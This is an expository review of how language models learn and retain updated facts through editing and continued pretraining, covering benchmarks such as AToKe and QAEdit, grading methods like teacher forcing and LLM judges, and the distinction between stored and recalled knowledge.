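AToKe, the benchmark that Yin and colleagues built to show how editing erases a model's knowledge of past facts, separates the two periods from the start. Its facts come from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia, and are labelled with the years in which they were true. Yin and colleagues arranged them in chains, such as the successive heads of the US government. For each chain, they treated the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall as the model's present. Of nearly 170,000 chains, 8,820 remained after this check. Each of these ends with an invented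 fact set in the future, so there is always a new fact to edit in.

An edit moves the model one step along the chain, for example from Barack Obama to Donald Trump. The researchers ask about both men in two ways. An explicit question names the years ("from 2009 to 2017"), while a relative one uses words such as "current" or "previous". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a single edit. METO, the researchers' addition to existing methods, edits both the old and the new fact into the model with their dates, and also trains the model to supply the dates.

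| Editing method | Present, explicit | Present, relative | Past, explicit | Past, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 78.88 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 74.07 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

The relative questions are harder for every method, probably because the model has to work out the order of the facts instead of matching a date. An undated "Which is true?" similarly requires the model to work out which fact is current.

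Editing methods succeed on explicit questions about the present partly because the questions use the same wording as the edit. When Yin and colleagues paraphrased them, ROME's score fell slightly, to 97.01%. METO improves recall of the past about tenfold but leaves most questions about the past unanswered, and with MEMIT it lowers the score on the present by 13 points. These results come from direct edits to a single model from 2021. Judging from the Playground's check, continued pretraining seems to damage the old fact much less.

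### Remembering an update without accepting it

A date does not help if the model finds the update hard to believe. In the Playground, for example, the UN climate conferences become purely ceremonial, which a model has good reason to doubt. It may remember the articles and still judge the old fact to be true.

One of Li and Goyal's results is at least consistent with this. The models learned to predict the invented articles about equally well whether or not they went on to choose the new fact. Li and Goyal measured this with perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Llama's perplexity on the articles was 7.89 before training. After plain continued pretraining, it was 4.60 for articles about updates the model got right in the new-versus-old test, and 4.71 for articles about updates it got wrong. The difference was similarly small for the other training methods and for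 Mistral.

This evidence is indirect. Perplexity averages over every word of an article, and only a few of those words express the updated fact, so the average could hide a real difference in how well the model learned it. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the fact from a tendency to give the more familiar answer.

Changing the wording of the question could help to separate memorising an update from accepting it. A model asked "What did news articles in 2026 report about the UN climate conferences?" can choose the new fact without endorsing it. If it does so but chooses the old fact when asked what was true in January 2028, it has memorised the update without accepting it. The distinction matters especially after synthetic document finetuning, where researchers also use multiple-choice questions to test whether a model believes a claim they made up.

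## What do free-form questions add, and how are they graded?

A free-form question shows no options, so a model cannot reach the answer by elimination, and the question need not mention the old fact. Unlike a letter, the reply also shows whether the model gave the old fact, mixed it with the new one, made up a date or declined to answer. The drawback is that two common ways of scoring the same edited models can give results more than fifty percentage points apart.

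### What an open question can ask for

A free-form question about an update can ask for the new fact itself, for a detail of the event, for its causes or effects, or for a conclusion that follows from it.

Asking for the new fact directly ("What happened to H&M's business in Russia?") comes closest to ordinary use, and the wrong answers can show what the model has confused. O'Neill and colleagues taught models twenty invented facts one after another, then looked at the earlier facts on which the models now failed every question. Of 327 wrong answers, 225 contained something from a fact learned later, so the models were mixing up the facts. A multiple-choice test could have shown this only if its options had included the later facts.

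Details such as names and dates are hard to guess. A model guessing at random will pick the right month from four options a quarter of the time, but it will hardly ever produce an exact date. Questions about details also show how much of an article the model stored. The model that remembered Jamie Joseph's suspension but named the wrong opponent got full credit in multiple choice, and a free-form question about the opponent would have revealed the error.

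Questions about causes and effects test whether the model learned the context of the change. They often have several acceptable answers, which makes them harder to grade and easier to guess.

An application question works differently without options. In multiple choice, the correct conclusion is in view and may hint that something has changed. The Moscow shopper's question gives no such hint, so the model has to bring in the update by itself. (Whether a model that does so also believes the fact is a separate matter.)

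Li and Goyal's instructions to GPT-4o for the Playground also ask for one to three simple questions per article that contrast the situation before and after the change. Each answer should explain what used to be true, when it changed and what is true now. These questions test the update view most directly, because one reply has to contain both facts in the right order. Li and Goyal report scores for event details and for causes and consequences, but no separate score for these questions.

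### Supplying the new fact in the prompt

The Playground states the new fact in the prompt of every free-form question, which suits its aim of testing what else the model learned from the articles. A model that has learned the date of an event but still prefers the old fact can give the date once the prompt states the new one. The score therefore does not show whether the model would state the new fact without being told it. A model could answer all 4,200 questions correctly and still repeat an old fact when asked directly, such as that the Volvo XC40 Recharge gets over-the-air updates.

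Removing the statement from the prompt would not fully fix this, because the questions often contain it. GPT-4o had to write questions that a reader could understand without the article, with any names, dates and changes spelled out. The question "When did Volvo begin using its proprietary Volvo OS for vehicle software platforms?" therefore reveals the new system to the model. To test the update, a question has to leave out the change, such as "How does the XC40 Recharge get its software updates?"

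The statement also helps a model guess causes and effects. Without an untrained baseline, we can't tell how often the judge accepted such guesses, but we can calculate how often it would have to accept them to change the conclusion.

After memory conditioned training, Llama scored 65.9% on causes and consequences and 52.5% on event details. If guessing never helps with details, only the first score needs correcting for an untrained score *b*, as before, with (0.659 − *b*) / (1 − *b*). The corrected score falls to 52.5% when *b* is 28%. For Mistral, which scored 68.6% and 64.3%, the two scores become equal when *b* is 12%. Neither value of *b* seems implausible for a model that can read the new fact. Li and Goyal's finding that models learn causes and effects better than names and numbers may therefore be partly or even wholly due to guessing. Giving the untrained models the same prompts would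 be an easy way to settle the question.

### Four ways to score an answer

Liu and colleagues explain the usual scoring rules with the example question "Where does Mike work?", for which the reference answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology".

Under exact match, a program checks whether the model's written answer is identical to the reference. If the reference is "Illinois Institute of Technology", both "IIT" and "Mike works at the Illinois Institute of Technology." fail. The rule can be extremely strict. On the ZsRE questions that Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, exact match accepted only 0.5% of the replies that a judge model had marked as agreeing with the reference. On CounterFact, where the model completes a sentence, it accepted more of such replies (35.7%), probably because a completion tends to begin with the answer.

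A looser version only checks whether the reply contains the reference. It accepts the full sentence about Mike, but would also accept "Mike has never worked at the Illinois Institute of Technology."

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next word. The method comes from training, where a model always predicts the next word of a real text. As a test, it works like this, if we treat each word as one token:

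1. The model reads the question and predicts the first word. Suppose it predicts "Massachusetts", which is wrong.
2. The program discards this word and puts "Illinois" after the question.
3. The model now predicts "Institute", which is right.
4. The program supplies each correct word in turn, and the model also gets "of" and "Technology" right.

The model scores three out of four, or 75%, even though it would have named a different university on its own. The test also stops after the fourth word, so it doesn't measure whether the model would end its answer there.

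In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, each word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. For a question *x* with the correct answer *y*₁, *y*₂, …, the two methods differ only in what comes before word *j*:

- Teacher forcing takes the most probable word given *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁.
- Free generation takes the most probable word given *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ⱼ₋₁, where *ŷ* marks the model's own words.

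One early mistake can therefore spoil the rest of a freely generated answer, as it would for a user.

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply agrees with the reference. It can recognise that "IIT" is correct, but it takes more compute than a string comparison, and its verdicts depend on its instructions.

Gu and colleagues scored the same edited models in three ways. The table gives the percentage of edits that each method counted as successful.

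| Editing method | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Under teacher forcing, the unedited model gets credit for almost half of the new answers. The three editing methods rank in the same order under every grading method, but RLEdit leads UltraEdit by 14.0 points under exact match and by only 2.3 under the judge.

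With RLEdit, the judge is stricter than exact match, which is odd because a reply identical to the reference should also pass the judge. The two methods probably scored different stretches of text. The new answers are mostly shorter than five tokens, but Gu and colleagues note that judging setups often let a model write up to 512, and they argue that this mismatch biases the judge. However, a judge that reads further may also find real errors that a short comparison misses.

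### How much the scoring rules inflate results

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated why editing methods with near-perfect published scores seemed to work so poorly in practice. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited the right answers into Llama-2-7b-chat for questions it had got wrong. When the model generated answers freely and an LLM judged them, as in ordinary question answering, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research.

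Success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%, but its questions might have been harder, so Yang and colleagues also applied both kinds of grading to two established benchmarks. Averaged over three models, success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so most of the drop on QAEdit comes from the grading.

They then changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table gives their results as percentages, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory components.

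| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test for editing methods | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add the instruction "Please answer the question" | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace the share of matching tokens with an LLM judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
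| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing and cutting the reply to the length of the right answer account for most of the inflation, and both use information that no user could supply. For every method except GRACE, the last step lowers the score the most. Each effect's size also depends on the other conditions. Without the added instruction, the test prompt is identical to the one used for editing, and replacing teacher forcing changes little. FT-M stays at 100.0% and ROME falls only to 96.7%. But letting the model edited with FT-M decide where to stop then cuts its score to 20.2%.

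Many of the errors in the last step come after the model has given the right answer. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave April 1st as the answer to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Yang and colleagues told their judge to reject both repetition and contradiction.

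This rule is fair for a product, because users don't want an assistant that repeats itself. It is too harsh as a test of whether the model learned the fact, because the model that repeats Röntgen's name can recall who won the prize but can't end its answer. The 96% overstates how much the models learned, and the 38.5% probably understates it.

The usual editing test also overstates success when edits accumulate. After 1,000 sequential edits on QAEdit, average success across the methods was about 9% when the models generated answers freely and a judge graded them. The usual test gave averages between 37% and 49%, depending on the model.

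### What editing papers use in 2026

Several editing papers from 2026 use free generation, but they differ in how much they let the model write and how they grade it. Jung and colleagues found that after a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 91.2% under teacher forcing and 60.4% in free generation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.6% and 20.1%. They stop each reply after 16 tokens and look for the new answer in it. They also use GPT-4o as a judge, which lowers their own method's score from 83.0% to 77.5%.

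*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses free generation, with a limit of 50 tokens for ordinary models and 1,024 for a reasoning model. A reasoning model needs the longer limit because it may use up 50 tokens before it reaches an answer. The paper checks its scoring against human judgments on a subset of examples.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge write a short explanation and then give scores from 0 to 5, choosing the lower score when in doubt. The paper also compares these scores with human ratings. However, Gu and colleagues report that the papers introducing AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit still used teacher forcing.

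### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill and colleagues designed their test to distinguish repeating a fact from using it. Claude Sonnet 5 invented 247 facts, most of which contradict ordinary knowledge, and wrote the training examples and the test questions in separate calls. Each fact has five types of question. The table describes them for Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts in the cold, and gives the answers that strict grading requires. Lenient grading also accepts a reply that only states the fact.

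| Type | What the question asks | Answer required under strict grading |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When the metal changes between solid and liquid | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What a temperature under −10 °C does to it | Makes it melt |
| Application | How someone could melt a solid piece of it | By chilling the piece to below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a container made of it could hold liquid nitrogen without melting | No, because the nitrogen is cold enough to melt it |
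| Counterfactual | How its response to cold differs from that of other metals | It turns liquid |

GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 confirmed the grades. Under lenient grading, the original model scored 4% without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it. These scores provide low and high reference points, which the Playground's free-form scores lack.

The score is only 4% because a model that has never heard of Zorvathine will answer, wrongly, that cold keeps the metal solid. The counterfactual question is the exception, because its wording ("unlike an ordinary metal") strongly suggests that the right answer is the opposite of the one the model would normally give. O'Neill and colleagues leave this type out when they measure how well models retain earlier facts.

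The experiment compared two kinds of training data. With repeated statements, the model trained on the same sentence repeated in two fixed formats. With varied examples, it trained on 24 different texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with the rule that the fact breaks. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. The pattern was the same for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

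The varied examples include consequences of the fact, so the model might only have learned to answer the kinds of question on the test. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 recall and rewording prompts with no worked applications. The gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve accuracy on application, composition or counterfactual questions, although recall and paraphrase accuracy stayed high. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can state the fact would therefore miss most of the difference between the two kinds of data.

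The difference grew when the model learned twenty facts in sequence. Strict accuracy on the first nineteen was then 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Accuracy on the earlier facts depended on how the model learned the later ones. In an experiment with one original fact and ten later ones, strict accuracy on the original was below 10% when the model learned the later facts from repeated statements and above 44% when it learned them from varied examples, regardless of how it had learned the original.

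Part of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes, since training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than training on varied texts. The training also damaged the model's general abilities. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on a mixed set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

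The damage affects what counts as a good score. After twenty rounds of training, the model answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt, and 45.6% without it. It is fairer to compare the 45.6% with 77.4%, since some of the errors occur because the model has become worse at using even the facts in its prompt. A score of 1% also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because the trained models still give many of the original statements a higher probability than they did before training.

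### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If it accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of the right ones, a model with a true score *s* will receive

*p* = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

Suppose two training methods both have a true score of 50%, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers from either. If it accepts 10% of one model's wrong answers, that model scores 52.5%. If the other model's wrong answers are vaguer and the judge accepts 25% of them, that model scores 60%. This 7.5-point difference is as large as the advantage Li and Goyal found for memory conditioned training over rephrased articles for Mistral on causes and consequences. Their result may well be sound, but a gap of this size is convincing only if the judge's error rates are similar for both methods.

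The information given to an LLM judge may matter more than the choice of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only this information on seven benchmarks. It had a larger effect than the choice among three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. About a tenth of the source text accounted for almost all of the effect.

In the Playground, GPT-4o-mini compares each reply with the evidence articles. This is better than relying on its own knowledge, because the events are invented and it could not otherwise check a date. But each update has five articles with different details, so a judge that saw only one could reject a correct detail from another. Based on Kumar and colleagues' result, giving the judge the right passage would probably help more than using a stronger judge.

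### Partial answers and refusals

Some answers are only partly right, and whether they get credit depends on the grading instructions. Yang and colleagues' judge rejects "Malia" when asked to grade an answer about the names of Barack Obama's children, because the reference also includes Sasha. O'Neill and colleagues' lenient grade would give credit for a similar partial answer, as long as it states the relevant fact.

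Another solution is to grade replies on a scale, but the average is hard to interpret. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, a reply to a two-step question scores 3 out of 5 if it completes the first step and then goes off topic. If scores are converted proportionally to a 0–100 scale, a model that does this on every question would score 60, the same as one that answers three-fifths of the questions perfectly and scores 0 on the rest. Another reply in the paper states the new fact and then retracts it in favour of the old one. The judge gives it 0, while a program that searches for the new answer's name might count it as correct.

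The same kind of program can give credit to a model that has broken down. Jung and colleagues show replies from models after 1,000 edits, one of which changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's nationality from American to Canadian. The model edited with WISE answered "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada", which contains the right answer, but it gave the same reply when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

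The model edited with AlphaEdit replied that it had no information on Strayer. Researchers can count such refusals as wrong or leave them out. Calderon and colleagues leave out answers that the grader can't mark as right or wrong, which suits their aim of learning whether a model tends to be right when it answers. In a test of updating, the choice can reverse the impression that a score gives. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Llama answered 17.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 72.5%. Without the refusals, its score would be 17.1 / (100 − 72.5), or about 62%. Because the two scores give such different pictures of the model, it is safer to report the shares of correct, incorrect and declined answers separately.

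Replies that run into the length limit raise the same problem. When O'Neill and colleagues left these out, the gap between lenient and strict accuracy after training on repeated statements changed by −0.1 points for application questions, +1.2 for composition and +1.6 for counterfactual ones, so the exclusion made little difference. They also dropped one of their sixteen combinations of data and training method from a later comparison because its model had collapsed into repetitive text. That exclusion is more questionable, since the training caused the collapse.

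## When a model cannot answer, was the fact never stored or only not found?

Suppose a model trained on the Volvo articles gives the wrong date for the switch to Volvo's own operating system. It may never have stored the date, or it may have the date in its weights but fail to retrieve it for this question. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. More training on the articles could supply a missing fact, but a stored fact that the model fails to retrieve may only need training on more varied wording, or a prompt that lets the model think before it answers. When a fact has been updated, the model may also be able to retrieve both versions and still give the old one.

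### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Questions | Sense tested | Example |
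|---|---|---|
| One passage to complete | Stored | The Wikipedia text on the band, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| One question after the passage | Stored | The same text, then a question asking for the bassist's name |
| Two direct questions | Recalled | Which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians? |
| Two reverse questions | Recalled | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? |
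| Four multiple-choice versions | Recognised | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options |

As explained earlier, a model encodes a fact if it passes either passage task, and knows it if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers did not let models think (write text before answering) when measuring encoding, because a thinking model might work out the missing words from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking. Thirteen models produced about 4.5 million answers.

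Calderon and colleagues then sorted the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
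| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but the figures in its table add up to 26% and 34%.) Even with thinking, they fail to recall 11–12%. When these models answer wrongly, they are therefore much more likely to have failed to recall the fact than never to have stored it. The smallest Gemma model encodes only 14% of the facts, so its wrong answers are usually about facts it never stored. As the Gemma models grow from 1 to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rise from 13% to 32%.

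Recall is worst for rarely read subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth and 84.6% of those from the most-visited fifth.

Reverse questions are also hard. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question follows the order of the Wikipedia text but 74% when the question reverses it. Earlier research called this the "reversal curse" and often attributed it to models learning an association in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, and nine of the thirteen models did better on them. They argue that a model that can pick out the answer must have the association in some form.

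The argument depends on how plausible the wrong options are. In the multiple-choice version of the reverse question about Paterson, one wrong option is Friends Again, which the question rules out by naming it as the musicians' former band. If many reversed questions have wrong options like this, models could do well on them by elimination. The result is still evidence against purely one-way storage, though weaker than it appears from the scores.

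Guessing could also inflate the encoding figures, since a passage of about a hundred words may hint at how it continues. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to select only endings that a reader could not guess. The 1-billion-weight model's low score suggests that few of these endings are easy to guess, although a stronger model would presumably guess better.

### What carries over to updates

Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change. No old answer competes with Bobby Paterson, so a model that names someone else has no strong reason to prefer that person. A model that wrongly answers a question about H&M may be giving an old fact that it learned from thousands of documents. The five profiles do not include this case. To cover it, a researcher could count how many of the eight answers to each question give the new fact, the old fact or something else.

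The distinction between storing and recalling also applies to the Playground's new facts. They are extremely rare, with only five articles each, so the result for rare subjects suggests that a model might store many of them but recall few.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that reuse Wikipedia's phrases with natural rewordings and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests, but this result probably doesn't carry over to new facts. The model that Xu and colleagues trained repeatedly on one sentence mostly failed on rephrased questions about it. A new fact may have appeared in very few wordings, while a fact from original training has usually appeared in many.

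Reverse questions need two named things to swap, such as a football club and its new coach. Most of the Playground's updates change a whole situation and have no such pair.

The passage test could work on evidence documents, with a few changes:

1. Cut a training article off just before an invented detail that appears nowhere earlier in it. One article about Intuit, for example, puts QuickBooks' user base at over 7.5 million by late 2025, so the passage would stop before the number.
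2. Have the trained model continue the passage eight times without thinking, and have an LLM judge compare each continuation with the article.
3. Give the untrained model the same passage, and drop any detail that it can guess.
4. Ask the trained model for the detail in a free-form question without the passage.

If the model completes the passage correctly but cannot answer the question, its weights store the detail and the question does not elicit it. The test works better for details than for the new fact itself, because news articles usually state their main point in the headline. A passage long enough to give the model much context would already contain the answer.

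If a model cannot continue an article with the correct detail, that is weak evidence that it never stored the detail, especially after a single round of training on each article. A model that can continue the article may have learned only a string of words.

### Perplexity on the evidence documents

Li and Goyal did not run a passage test, but their perplexity scores show how well the models predicted the articles after training. For a text of *N* tokens,

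perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Depending on the method, training lowered perplexity on the invented articles from 7.89 to 4.32–4.71 for Llama and from 5.86 to 2.85–3.00 for Mistral. This drop shows that the models learned something from the articles.

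Perplexity was almost the same for articles about updates that a model got right and for those about updates it got wrong. ROUGE-1, another measure of memorisation, which compares the words in two texts, did not distinguish the training methods either. Llama scored 0.53 with all three, although memory conditioned training gave far better multiple-choice results than the other two. Li and Goyal conclude that perplexity does not indicate how well a model has memorised an update.

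Their figures may contain more signal than they acknowledge. For Llama after plain training, the new-versus-old test gave 4.60 for the articles behind right answers and 4.71 for the others, a gap of log(4.71/4.60) = 0.024 per token. Over an average evidence article of about 660 tokens, the gap adds up to about 15.6. If ten tokens expressed the new fact and accounted for the entire gap, the model would give each of them nearly five times as much probability in the articles behind its right answers as in the others. Averaging over 660 tokens would hide almost all of this difference.

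In all twelve comparisons that Li and Goyal report, covering two models, three training methods and two multiple-choice tests, perplexity is lower on the articles whose questions the model answered correctly. The comparisons reuse the same articles, so they are not independent, and the articles with lower perplexity may have been easier to predict even before training. A better measure would cover only the tokens that express the new fact and subtract the model's score before training.

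Li and Goyal also point out that the models prefer the old facts even though these have a much higher perplexity (about 11 to 12.5 for Llama) than the new articles. This comparison is hard to interpret because each old fact is a single sentence and each article is hundreds of words long. The opening words of any text are hard to predict, and they make up most of a single sentence.

### Facts that fail every question

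O'Neill and colleagues avoid the problem of long articles by tracking the probability of one fixed sentence for each invented fact, such as the statement that Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. If ℓ is the logarithm of that probability, the share of the original gain that remains after later training is

*r* = (ℓ now − ℓ before learning) / (ℓ just after learning − ℓ before learning).

Learning a fact makes a sentence that states it more probable to the model, and the share of this gain that remains after later training can show whether the model still stores something of the fact. The share is 1 just after the model has learned the fact and 0 if the sentence has become as improbable as it was at the start. In one experiment, a model learned twenty facts one after another from repeated statements. In 54 cases, pooled over three runs, it then gave no strictly correct answer to any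 question about an earlier fact. In the median one of these cases, 69% of the gain remained. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact, which also suggests that the later training redirected the model's answers without removing everything it had learned before.

The finding applies mainly to training on repeated statements, since only three cases met the same condition after training on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered, for example by reading them from the model's internal states.

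A rise in a sentence's probability also may not show that the model stored the fact, because that probability depends on every word, including the made-up name and the ordinary phrases around it. A model could learn to spell "Zorvathine" and to expect a sentence about a melting point, and so give the statement a much higher probability, without retaining that the metal melts in the cold. One could test this by comparing the sentence with a false version in which Zorvathine melts when it warms up. If the true version's probability still rose more, the model would have kept the fact as well as the sentence pattern.

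General damage to the model might also explain some of the failures. O'Neill and colleagues checked whether models could still use facts placed in their prompts, but they report results only for models trained on varied examples. The 54 failures come from models trained on repeated statements, and those models may have been damaged more.

### Old facts that survive an edit

The same question arises for the old fact when a model stops giving it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* provides stronger evidence than a raised probability, because its experiment brings the old answers back. The researchers used ROME and MEMIT to edit false facts into GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They then trained a mask, a list of weights to set to zero, so that the models would again favour the original answers to 3,000 edited questions. The mask could zero only 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights.

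They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. The models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases without the mask and in 68% to 82% with it. This measure only compares two probabilities, so it has the same weakness as the efficacy score for edits. But the researchers also checked the model's most probable next word, which was the same as before the edit in 60% to 78% of cases.

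Since one mask reverses many unrelated edits, it can't contain the original answers, which must come from the rest of the network. The researchers traced the effect to attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. An edit adds a strong signal that later attention layers concentrate on, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

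Because ROME and MEMIT change only one or a few layers, it is less surprising that the old facts survive elsewhere in the model. Continued pretraining can change every layer, so the mask experiment does not show what happens to old facts after such training. Better evidence comes from the Playground's dated True/False check, in which the trained models still accepted nearly all of the old facts.

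### Looking for answers inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's weights can look for knowledge that never appears in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

An answer's score can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability that it writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The score can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model processes the question and answer. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every visible score, the model has hidden knowledge.

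One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the answers by probability puts the correct one ahead in three of the eight pairs, while the probe gets all eight right.

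The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best visible score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeating a free-form question many times therefore does not guarantee finding what a model has stored.

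The probe can only score an answer it is given, so it detects a form of recognition. It may also use cues other than the fact itself, such as the word "Volvo" appearing in both the question and the answer. With an updated fact, a probe that has learned to tell true statements from false ones might score both the old and new versions highly, because each was true at some time according to the model's training data. Its scores could show that the weights hold both versions, but not which one the model treats as current.

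### Thinking as an aid to recall

If a fact is in the weights but the model fails to retrieve it, a different prompt may bring it out. A prompt can also keep a model from giving a fact it has stored. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered correctly in two wordings and pressed the model until it accepted a false answer. When they asked again with the whole conversation in the prompt, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. With only the original question and a neutral reply in the prompt, it answered correctly in 42 of the 46. The weights were the same both times, so missing storage cannot explain the difference. The difference was not statistically reliable for the other models they tested this way.

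In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking also made these models more consistent over eight attempts, so the gains did not come from trying a wider range of answers.

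The pattern was different for Gemma 3, which thinks only when prompted to. Thinking made it more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right every time. Like Gemma 3, the Playground's Llama and Mistral had no special training in thinking, so their gains from a chain of thought may have a different cause from GPT-5's.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with simple factual questions, which require no chain of logical steps. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so the extra computation evidently helps whatever the text contains.

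The content of the reasoning also helps. The researchers extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer and put the rest in the prompt. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but it gave the right name after reading a list of the earlier kings.

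This kind of recall is risky because the model may make up the related facts. On the second set of questions, reasoning with only correct facts led to the right answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% when at least one fact was wrong. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Most of the real recollections in the Playground's chains of thought mixed true details with invented ones, so the invented details may be lowering its scores.

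*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions and found that by default they do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Training that rewards correct answers can improve this reasoning. A model that fails a question with thinking switched on may therefore still answer it correctly with a better prompt.

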